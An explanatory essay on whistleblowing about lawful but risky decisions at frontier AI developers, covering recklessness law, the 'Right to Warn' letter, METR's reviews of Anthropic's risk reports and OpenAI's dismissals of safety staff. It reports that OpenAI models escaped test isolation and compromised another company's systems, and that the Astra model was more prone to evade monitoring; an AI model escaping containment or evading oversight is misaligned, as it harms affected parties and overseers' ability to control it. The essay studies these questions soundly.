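# Whistleblowing about lawful but allegedly reckless conduct at AI developers

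## Risky decisions at AI companies that break no law

A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who discloses information about its conduct to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a senior manager, regulator, legislator or journalist. In the familiar case, the whistleblower reports a crime, as when an accountant finds that the books are false and tells the authorities.

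Some employees of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence believe that their employer is taking a serious risk with other people's safety, but cannot name a law it is breaking. Often it is breaking none, because American law leaves most decisions about building and testing these systems to the companies. Such an employee has to decide whether the danger justifies disclosing company information, and may lose their job for doing so.

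### What a frontier developer decides for itself

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though some statutes define the term more narrowly. Before the company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outsiders test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company largely decides how long they get. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 but, by April 2025, only days for a newer model, o3. A legal minimum is still only a proposal. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggested that a legislature start by requiring ten calendar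 days, and perhaps go up to ninety, before a company may use a new model internally for anything but safety testing.

The company also decides how well to guard the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control. The company likewise decides how well to secure its test environments, the isolated computer systems in which staff try out what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) that, during cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

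Managers also decide how fast to develop and release models. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a coming model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the threshold came from the company's own Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Managers at both companies could have chosen to speed up instead.

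California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank survey. California's law, SB 53, relies on developers to design and carry out their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims, an arrangement described in Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that provides for government review of a model up to 30 days before release, but the order expressly states that it creates no mandate, according to an analysis in Just Security.

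It is unclear how voluntary the review is in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework the administration later wrote is voluntary "in name only". The administration has declined to publish it, so outsiders can't easily tell how much freedom it leaves. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing protocols and evaluation gates before deployment, which suggests that federal law did not already require them.

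### What "lawful" and "reckless" mean

Here, a decision is lawful if it breached no statute, regulation or settled legal duty that anyone could have identified when the company made it. The date matters because courts can take years to decide what the law requires of a new technology. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of Napster, the file-sharing service that started in 1999. At first, it was unclear whether its practices were illegal. By the time courts had settled the question, new sites with slightly different technology had appeared, and lower courts held those legal until the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. An employee of one of those sites in 2003 would have struggled to tell whether there was a violation to report.

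"Reckless" has a technical legal meaning. The usual reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures and that has no legal force of its own. Under its section 2.02, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. The person therefore has to know about the risk. Someone who should have noticed it but didn't is at most negligent, which the Code treats as a separate and lesser kind of fault.

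Whether a decision is reckless depends largely on whether the risk is "unjustifiable." People often take substantial risks for good reasons. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, quoting the Code's reporter, gives the example of a surgeon, whose dangerous operation need not be reckless if it serves a proper purpose. A manager who rushes a model's release may have a purpose too. The model might help defenders find flaws in their software, or a competitor with worse safeguards might be about to release something similar. Whether such a reason is good enough depends on how large the risk is, and the manager and the employee usually disagree about that.

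Conduct can be reckless without a court ruling that it is. Under the Code's definition, recklessness depends on what a person knew and did at the time. A man who fires a rifle into a wood where he knows people are camping is reckless when he pulls the trigger, whether or not he hits anyone. The Code treats recklessness as an element of offences rather than an offence by itself, so a court may never rule on conduct that fits the definition if no offence covers it.

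City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* (2025) quotes a tester of OpenAI's models who called the company's shortened safety testing "reckless". Neither Britain nor the United States had binding regulation on such testing at the time. OpenAI insisted that it was still putting safety first, through automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models. Proving the tester's allegation would require evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew and how likely the shorter tests were to miss something dangerous.

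### Dismissal, retaliation and protected disclosure

Most American employees work "at will". In every state except Montana, either side can end such a job at any time for any reason that is not illegal, according to the federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025). California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, applies this rule to any job without a specified term (*CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). Most other countries require an employer to have cause, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The exception to at-will employment that American courts recognise most widely protects employees against dismissals that offend public policy, though most states look for that policy only in their constitutions and statutes. A researcher fired for telling the board that testing was too short therefore has to find a particular rule that makes that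 reason for dismissal illegal.

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other punishment for a disclosure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces more than twenty federal whistleblower laws, counts any action that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern, including leaving someone out of important meetings. OSHA gives the example of a worker who calls the agency about a fire hazard, tells the employer about the call, and a few days later cannot swap shifts although everyone else still can. To find that an employer broke the law, OSHA must establish that the employee did something the statute protects, that the employer knew or suspected it, and that the employer acted against the employee because of the protected act. An employer can therefore punish an employee for a disclosure without breaking the law if no statute protects that disclosure.

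A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish an employee for making. Each statute has its own list of subjects that such reports can cover. The usual test is whether the employee's belief was reasonable, meaning that a person with the same information could have believed the same thing, even if it was mistaken. OSHA generally treats a report as protected even if the conduct turns out to have been legal, provided the employee reasonably and in good faith believed it was illegal. Most US statutes require the belief to be about a violation of law, though some protect warnings of serious danger even when there is no violation. An employee who is right about a danger that no law forbids may therefore have no protection, even though one who is reasonably wrong about the law can have it.

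### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees raised this problem publicly on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it. By TIME's count, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

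The signatories argued that AI companies held a great deal of private information about what their systems could do and how well their protective measures worked. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The signatories said that until governments could oversee the companies properly, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. Yet broad confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that concerned them were "not yet regulated".

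One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

The letter made four requests, all of them to the companies and none to legislators:

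1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested financial benefits.
2. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way for present and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
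4. They should not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the boldest because it covers information that the company is entitled to keep secret. The signatories qualified it by accepting that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should keep the freedom to go to the public.

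OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that employees already had an anonymous hotline, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* (2024). Lawyers TechTarget consulted mostly shared the letter's view of the law. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, was more hopeful. He thought the public policy exception in about 45 states should cover a valid concern about catastrophe. That may be optimistic, because many of those states recognize only public policy found in their own statutes. Part of the letter is now out of date, because three states have since required some disclosure from developers. But those laws still leave decisions about testing, security and pace to the companies.

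### Three invented cases

In real disputes, the facts are contested, and often someone has lied or broken a promise, which complicates the legal question. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can be persuaded to plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that staff think anyone could get around, and misstates the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold find it highly uncertain whether even this company has broken the law. Three simpler cases, which involve no false statements, isolate the decision itself.

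In case A, a company cuts planned dangerous-capability testing from eight weeks to two, having published no promise about its length. This is close to what the tester complained of in 2025. Managers accused of recklessness can reply that they disregarded no risk they knew of, since nobody can say what the other six weeks would have found. Critics can answer that the managers planned eight weeks because they knew the model might be dangerous, and then chose not to find out whether it was.

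In case B, a company protects model weights less well than its own security team advised. The managers can hardly claim ignorance, but they can argue that the advice was too cautious, or that stricter security would have slowed research more than the extra safety was worth. Harm would also require someone to steal the weights, and the likelihood of theft depends on the attackers. The security team may know more about them than the managers do, though perhaps not much more.

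In case C, a company starts training a much stronger model while safety staff say the safeguards for the current one are inadequate. Even if the staff are right about the current model and the managers agree, the two sides can differ over whether training the next one is dangerous. Training a model does not mean releasing it, so the company might fix the safeguards in the months before the new model is ready. But the stronger model might also get around them sooner than anyone expected, perhaps while still being tested.

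## How disagreeing with a decision differs from reporting wrongdoing

Broadly defined, a whistleblower is anyone inside a company who tells a regulator or a journalist about its conduct, which would include the employees in cases A, B and C. But most scholars add a condition about the conduct, and under some of their definitions an employee who thinks a lawful decision is too risky is only a dissenter. Martin (2008) describes dissent as questioning or challenging a dominant belief system, one that most people accept or that the people in charge hold, so people can dissent even when nobody has done anything wrong.

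Whether an official classifies a complaint as a report of wrongdoing or a disagreement with a decision can affect what happens to it. According to Twin Cities Business' *What Makes Someone Blow the Whistle?*, the US federal government warns users of one of its reporting tools that the tool is for wrongdoing and "not personal grievances, policy disputes, or management disagreements". An official who sees a complaint that testing was too short as a management disagreement may stop reading it.

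### What scholars count as whistleblowing

Hersh observed in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* (2023) that whistleblowing has no universally agreed definition, but that most definitions cover more than illegal conduct. Researchers now most often use the definition in Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which is the disclosure by present or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act.

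For lawful decisions, the important word is "illegitimate". Following the sociologist Max Weber, Near and Miceli call an action legitimate if an organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to take it. For example, some firms once required workers to buy their products, and the practice stopped being legitimate when workers refused to accept it. On this account, employees who try to change a legitimate action are not blowing the whistle. Merely suggesting improvements to something they dislike may be "some other form of dissidence".

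Whether the employee in case A counts as a whistleblower therefore depends on whether the company had the authority to cut the tests. Near and Miceli leave that judgement to the employee, since they hold that illegitimacy is "in the eye of the beholder". Suppose two testers send the same memo to the same journalist. One believes that no company has the right to release a model after two weeks of tests, while the other believes that managers have that right but used it badly. Oddly, only the first is a whistleblower. This approach suits Near and Miceli's aim of predicting when people report and how organisations react, because people act on what they believe. It is less useful for judging whether the memo was justified.

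The philosopher Sissela Bok, in her book *Secrets* (1983), identified three elements in whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. Whistleblowers disagree publicly with people in authority, they do it from inside, so colleagues feel betrayed, and they hold particular people responsible. Bok thought dissent could concern any policy, whereas whistleblowers more narrowly aim to expose negligence or abuse, or to warn about a risk and say who is to blame for it. A warning about a lawful risk can therefore be whistleblowing. The employee in case B who tells a regulator which managers overruled the security team fits all three elements. Someone who writes that the whole industry is moving too fast is dissenting, but accuses nobody in particular.

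Ronald Duska argued in 1985 that employers have no right to demand loyalty, according to EBSCO's overview of the debate. Even if he is right, an employee who violates a confidentiality agreement still breaks a promise, which may be wrong for reasons other than disloyalty.

Bok also required the threat to be present or imminent. Under this requirement, an employee could blow the whistle on defects in a railway that carries passengers now or soon will, but not on possible problems in one that engineers have barely designed. This counts against the employee in case C, who is worried about a model that does not exist yet. The objection may be weak, though, because a developer can go from starting to train a model to using it internally within months, and some models have got past their controls while still being tested.

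Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrower definition with six necessary elements: the act, actor, subject, target, recipient and outcome. The disclosure must be deliberate and not required by the person's job. It must get onto the public record and go to an outside body that could correct the problem. Its subject must be illegality "or other wrongdoing" that is more than trivial, though the wrongdoing may be only suspected or anticipated. Under this definition, an employee who warns only the board is not a whistleblower, even if the company was breaking the law. An employee who tells a regulator about a lawful decision is a whistleblower only if the decision was wrong in some way beyond being unwise.

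None of these definitions requires a crime, but they are not much use for deciding when a lawful risk amounts to wrongdoing.

### Four questions to ask about a lawful decision

Four questions help to separate wrongdoing from a decision that the employee merely thinks is bad:

1. Is there a standard that the company has accepted or has to follow?
2. Would its leaders deny the conduct, or defend it?
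3. Does the disclosure reveal a fact or a judgment?
4. Could informed and reasonable people disagree about the decision?

A standard lets people judge a company's conduct without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is. Frontier developers have standards in their safety frameworks, but they wrote these themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's framework since the previous report. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that another revision had abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An employee who objected to that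 revision would be arguing about what the standard should be rather than reporting a breach of it.

It may be unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when the threshold is written down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, extensive private data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

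How leaders would respond matters because people usually hide what they expect others to condemn. If managers would admit that they cut the tests and explain why, the dispute is probably about policy. OpenAI responded roughly this way to the 2025 complaint about its shortened tests. If managers would instead claim to have run every test when they hadn't, they would be lying, and people can see that this is wrong without being experts on AI.

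This question can mislead in two ways. A company may have good reasons for secrecy, as in case B, where a public list of security weaknesses would mostly help thieves. So it's better to ask what leaders would tell someone with a right to know, such as the board. Leaders can also sincerely defend something terrible. Near and Miceli point out that a practice that looks illegitimate to a whistleblower may seem "perfectly correct" to the organisation's leaders, because they apply different rules or know something the whistleblower doesn't.

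Outsiders can check a fact for themselves, such as how long the tests lasted. If an employee says that two weeks of testing was too short, that is a judgment, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust the employee. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. An employee who spotted the gap first and reported it would have been reporting a fact, and a manager could hardly have defended the gap as a policy.

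Disagreeing with a decision and reporting wrongdoing often overlap. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same document was less sure. It put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, which is still below 2. The size of the speed-up is a matter of judgment, but an employee who disclosed the private wording would have been reporting a fact, and readers could have seen how close the estimate was to 2.

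Of the four questions, whether reasonable people could disagree is the hardest to answer for AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or falsify. Access to a company's private evidence doesn't necessarily help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence its evaluators saw had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain.

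People can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree about the decision, so disagreement about the risks of frontier AI does not by itself make a decision debatable. Suppose that one more day of testing might reveal a flaw that would otherwise kill 5,000 people, and that experts put the chance of this anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. Skipping the day would then cause between 5 and 250 deaths on average. The experts' estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but probably none of them would skip the test just to release the model a day sooner. It also matters who holds each view. Managers and colleagues who own shares in the company may be well informed, but their agreement that a release is fine is weaker evidence than the same view from someone with nothing to gain.

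### Concealment, broken promises, unacceptable risks and debatable choices

The answers separate four kinds of conduct that people often run together.

| Conduct | Standard | Leaders' likely response | What a disclosure mainly reveals | Could reasonable people disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing a known danger | Honesty, even with no written rule | Deny it or avoid the question | A fact | About the size of the danger, but hardly about hiding it |
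| Breaking a public commitment | The company's own promise | Deny the breach or reinterpret the promise | A fact, if the promise was clear | Mainly about what the promise meant |
| Imposing a risk that no reasonable decision-maker would accept | The general duty not to endanger others | Defend it | A judgment, with facts behind it | No, once they know the facts |
| Making a debatable choice | None, or one that the company met | Defend it | A judgment | Yes |

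Managers conceal a danger when they know about it and keep it from people who need the information to protect themselves or others. This can be lawful if no statute requires them to tell anyone, but it is still wrongdoing because honesty is among the most widely accepted moral standards. Managers can keep information confidential without concealing a danger. In case B, they could tell the board and a suitable government agency about the weak security without making it public.

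A broken commitment is often the easiest kind of wrongdoing to show, because the employee needs only the promise and evidence of what the company did. Whether breaking it was also unlawful is a separate question. A company that openly changes its promise before acting has not broken it, although people who relied on the old version may still feel cheated. It is harder to show that a company broke a vague promise. If it promised "appropriate" testing, for example, an employee who thinks two weeks is inappropriate is reporting a judgment.

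Imposing an unacceptable risk comes closest to recklessness, but employees are also most likely to fool themselves about whether a risk is unacceptable. Someone who has argued against a decision for months may find it hard to believe that any reasonable person could support it. One check is to ask colleagues who usually favour moving faster what they think of the decision. If they are appalled too, the concern is probably more than a difference of opinion. Their silence doesn't show that they approve, because they might be afraid to object.

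A debatable choice is not wrongdoing, and an employee who discloses one is a dissenter under Jubb's definition. Even so, reasonable people can make a choice that turns out to be catastrophic, and the dissenter may have foreseen it.

Both sides in a dispute have reasons to confuse disagreement with wrongdoing. An employee who is outraged by a decision can easily mistake the company's silence about it for a cover-up. Managers who have hidden a test result would rather call the dispute a difference of opinion over testing.

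### How one fact can change the case

As first described, case A is a debatable choice. The company never promised how long testing would last, and its managers would defend the shorter schedule. The employee can disclose that testing took two weeks, but this will alarm only people who already think two weeks is too short.

The case is different if a test in the second week showed that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and managers left this out of their summary for the board. An employee who discloses the result is reporting concealment. The tests are as short as before, and the law may be the same, but the board members no longer have to take the employee's word. They can look at the result and ask why nobody showed it to them.

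Suppose instead there was no such result, but the company had publicly promised eight weeks of tests before every release. Then it has broken a commitment, and the employee can show this without knowing how dangerous the model is, even if it later proves harmless.

Case B is harder to classify because the managers knew what their security team advised, but on the facts so far their decision looks debatable too. Suppose the team had found an intruder in the network that stores the model weights, and managers had put off a few hours of repairs to avoid interrupting a training run. They would be accepting a large, known danger to avoid a short delay, and it's hard to imagine an informed person calling that reasonable. If they had also told customers that the weights were secure, they would be concealing the danger as well. A disclosure can belong to more than one class, and a careful employee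 would present the allegations separately so that doubts about one don't discredit the other.

Case C is the most clearly debatable of the three because the employee's complaint depends on predictions about a model that the company has only begun to train. That would change if the company had publicly promised not to start training until the current model's safeguards reached a stated level, and the safeguards plainly hadn't reached it. By contrast, if independent experts had seen the same evidence as the safety staff and advised the company to go ahead, the employee could still think them wrong, but could hardly claim that no reasonable person would agree with the managers.

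Employees don't always know whether they disagree with a decision or have wrongdoing to report. A tester may think a dispute is only about the schedule because the damning result is in a folder the tester can't open. Another may be sure that managers hid a result that the board in fact discussed at length. Asking the right person inside the company might clear this up, if the employee can do so safely.

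### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A critic can also object to how a company reached a conclusion without rejecting the conclusion. METR did this in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August report, which covered February to July, had raised the company's estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

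Anthropic supported its estimate with a chain of claims, including that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. It also listed limitations, such as the possibility that models detect testing more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than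 the public evidence suggested.

Someone can agree with a conclusion and still reject the reasoning behind it. A bridge inspector might expect a bridge to stand because only light traffic uses it, and still think the engineer's calculations are worthless. The inspector would be right to complain, because the owner will presumably rely on the same calculations when heavier lorries arrive. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is also temporary, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last.

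The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review. This is somewhat reassuring, but reviewers who know a company can veto their work may write more cautiously from the start.

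METR had drawn the same distinction in May about an earlier report. METR (2026) agreed that the model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the company. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key area of research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. The miscount is a fact that anyone with the survey responses can check, but it weakened Anthropic's argument far less than METR's judgment that the survey was too small and too crude to reveal much about the risk.

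An employee who agreed with METR would have a more modest complaint than one who thought Anthropic's models were dangerous, and it would be easier to support. They would only need to show that the company had claimed more confidence than its evidence allowed, without knowing the true level of risk. On its own, the complaint is still a judgment about a debatable question, and Anthropic could reply that "low" was the best estimate available. The complaint would be more serious if the company had promised not to release a model until it could prove the model met a higher standard of safety.

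The examples missing from the public report are the closest thing in the episode to a concealed fact. But Anthropic showed them to METR and let METR tell the public that they made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, so it probably wasn't trying to hide them. If Anthropic had also kept them from METR, knowing that they undermined its public account, an employee who disclosed them would have been reporting concealment.

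## What AI employees have said or disclosed, and what happened to them

Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least five employees who had raised concerns about its security, its products or its ability to monitor its models. None of the five is publicly known to have accused the company of breaking the law. OpenAI denies dismissing any of them for speaking up, and said four of them had mishandled information. Other employees of AI companies resigned before speaking out, or signed a public letter that revealed no secrets.

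### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or its most important research ideas. His complaint resembled case B, and he named no law that OpenAI was breaking.

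Most of what outsiders know about the memo comes from Aschenbrenner's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, uses that interview to reconstruct the dismissal. Aschenbrenner said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few senior managers, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board then pressed managers about security, and the company gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

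OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that he and a colleague had allegedly leaked confidential information. Aschenbrenner disputes this. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers to get their comments on future safety measures. He says he removed sensitive details first and that colleagues often shared ideas this way.

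The alleged leak was therefore unrelated to the memo, which went only to people inside the company and on its board. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

Both accounts may be partly true. Managers could have sincerely thought sharing the document deserved some punishment, then punished Aschenbrenner more harshly because the memo had embarrassed them. Office politics may have mattered too. The Decoder notes that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The best evidence would be records of how OpenAI treated employees who sent similar documents to outsiders but hadn't upset anyone,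 but the company hasn't published any.

Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have sued. He later wrote a widely read series of essays about AI and started an investment firm. Outsiders still can't tell whether a foreign government could have stolen OpenAI's weights in 2023, the subject of the memo.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a campaign group's press release, summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that she had warned that the new "adult mode" would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. She objected inside the company, and nobody has publicly accused her of disclosing anything confidential.

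OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", KFGO reported. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The timing of the dismissal is weak evidence of a motive. A safety executive's job includes objecting to launches, so almost any dismissal of one will come soon after an objection. On the other hand, managers who wanted to get rid of a persistent critic might take a complaint about her more seriously than the same complaint about an ally. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether she had been arguing with the people who decided to dismiss her. Companies usually keep such records private, partly to protect people who complain, so the public may never see them unless the case reaches a court.

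Her warning was mostly a judgment about whether a product was ready. A claim that managers knew the safeguards were already letting illegal material through would have been a different kind of complaint, but none of the reported warnings includes one.

### Criticism that discloses nothing

Employees can also object in public without using company information, which makes it hard for an employer to call the objection a leak. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter alleged no violation and accused no particular company, so in Bok's terms it was dissent without accusation.

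The signatories' views were also fairly close to those of their bosses. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Altman backed him. The letter is therefore a poor test of how companies treat dissent, since a company can much more easily tolerate employees who ask for something its chief executive is about to ask for. So many people signed that punishing them all would also have been impractical.

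A letter like this shows the public that many insiders are worried, but it gives outsiders almost nothing they can check. The number of signatures may alarm readers who already trust AI researchers, but a sceptic can reply that 1,100 people with the same public information are no better informed than one.

Employees who resign can be more specific about one company, and the company can no longer fire them for it. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four prominent employees publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". An OpenAI researcher explained in a newspaper essay that she had left over the company's advertising plans, which she thought could lead it to manipulate users. Because she was criticising a business strategy,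 readers could judge her argument without seeing confidential documents.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI that reached a large audience, and later testified about it. Critics disputed Coxon's account. A former employee's claims about a company are no easier to check than a current employee's, and confidentiality agreements usually outlast the job. A former employee who wants to answer critics with documents therefore faces much the same choice as a current employee about whether to breach confidentiality.

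David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, the month in which the company's dismissal of three safety researchers became public.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

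Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes how all three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models' workings visible and to let outsiders examine them. Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so people or another program can read it and may notice a model planning something it shouldn't. On 1 September *The Information* published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design reportedly improved performance but made some of this reasoning harder for humans to see.

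A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), dated 9 September, noted that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. The senator asked why OpenAI had released it anyway. Someone could argue that the model was useful enough to justify the release, or that other safeguards made up for the reduced ability to monitor it. Whether that's right is a hard question of judgment, and the researchers' objection to this kind of design did not depend on OpenAI having broken a law.

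#### The investigation

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find its source, according to the Free Press Journal's summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation. In September its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

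Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in the chats with him. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to *The Information*.

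The disappearing messages don't prove much. Someone leaking secrets would want messages that delete themselves, but so would many people who work on security or simply like privacy. If the messages are gone, the researchers also can't easily use them to show that the conversations were harmless.

OpenAI had security reasons to worry about leaks, apart from any wish to silence critics. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging a room where the company held sensitive meetings. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, adds that at least some of the information in the investigation reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An outside researcher might need to know about a model's design to judge whether people can monitor it, but would have a less obvious need for a detailed description of the company's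 computer systems, which would be useful to a thief. However, the reports are too vague to show what anyone sent.

#### The dismissals and the letter

OpenAI dismissed the three around 1 October, saying at first that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three said nothing publicly until 8 October, when they published a four-page letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to three of the company's committees and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee.

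In the letter, the dismissed employees defended their conduct, but much of it was about what OpenAI should do next. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They also wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

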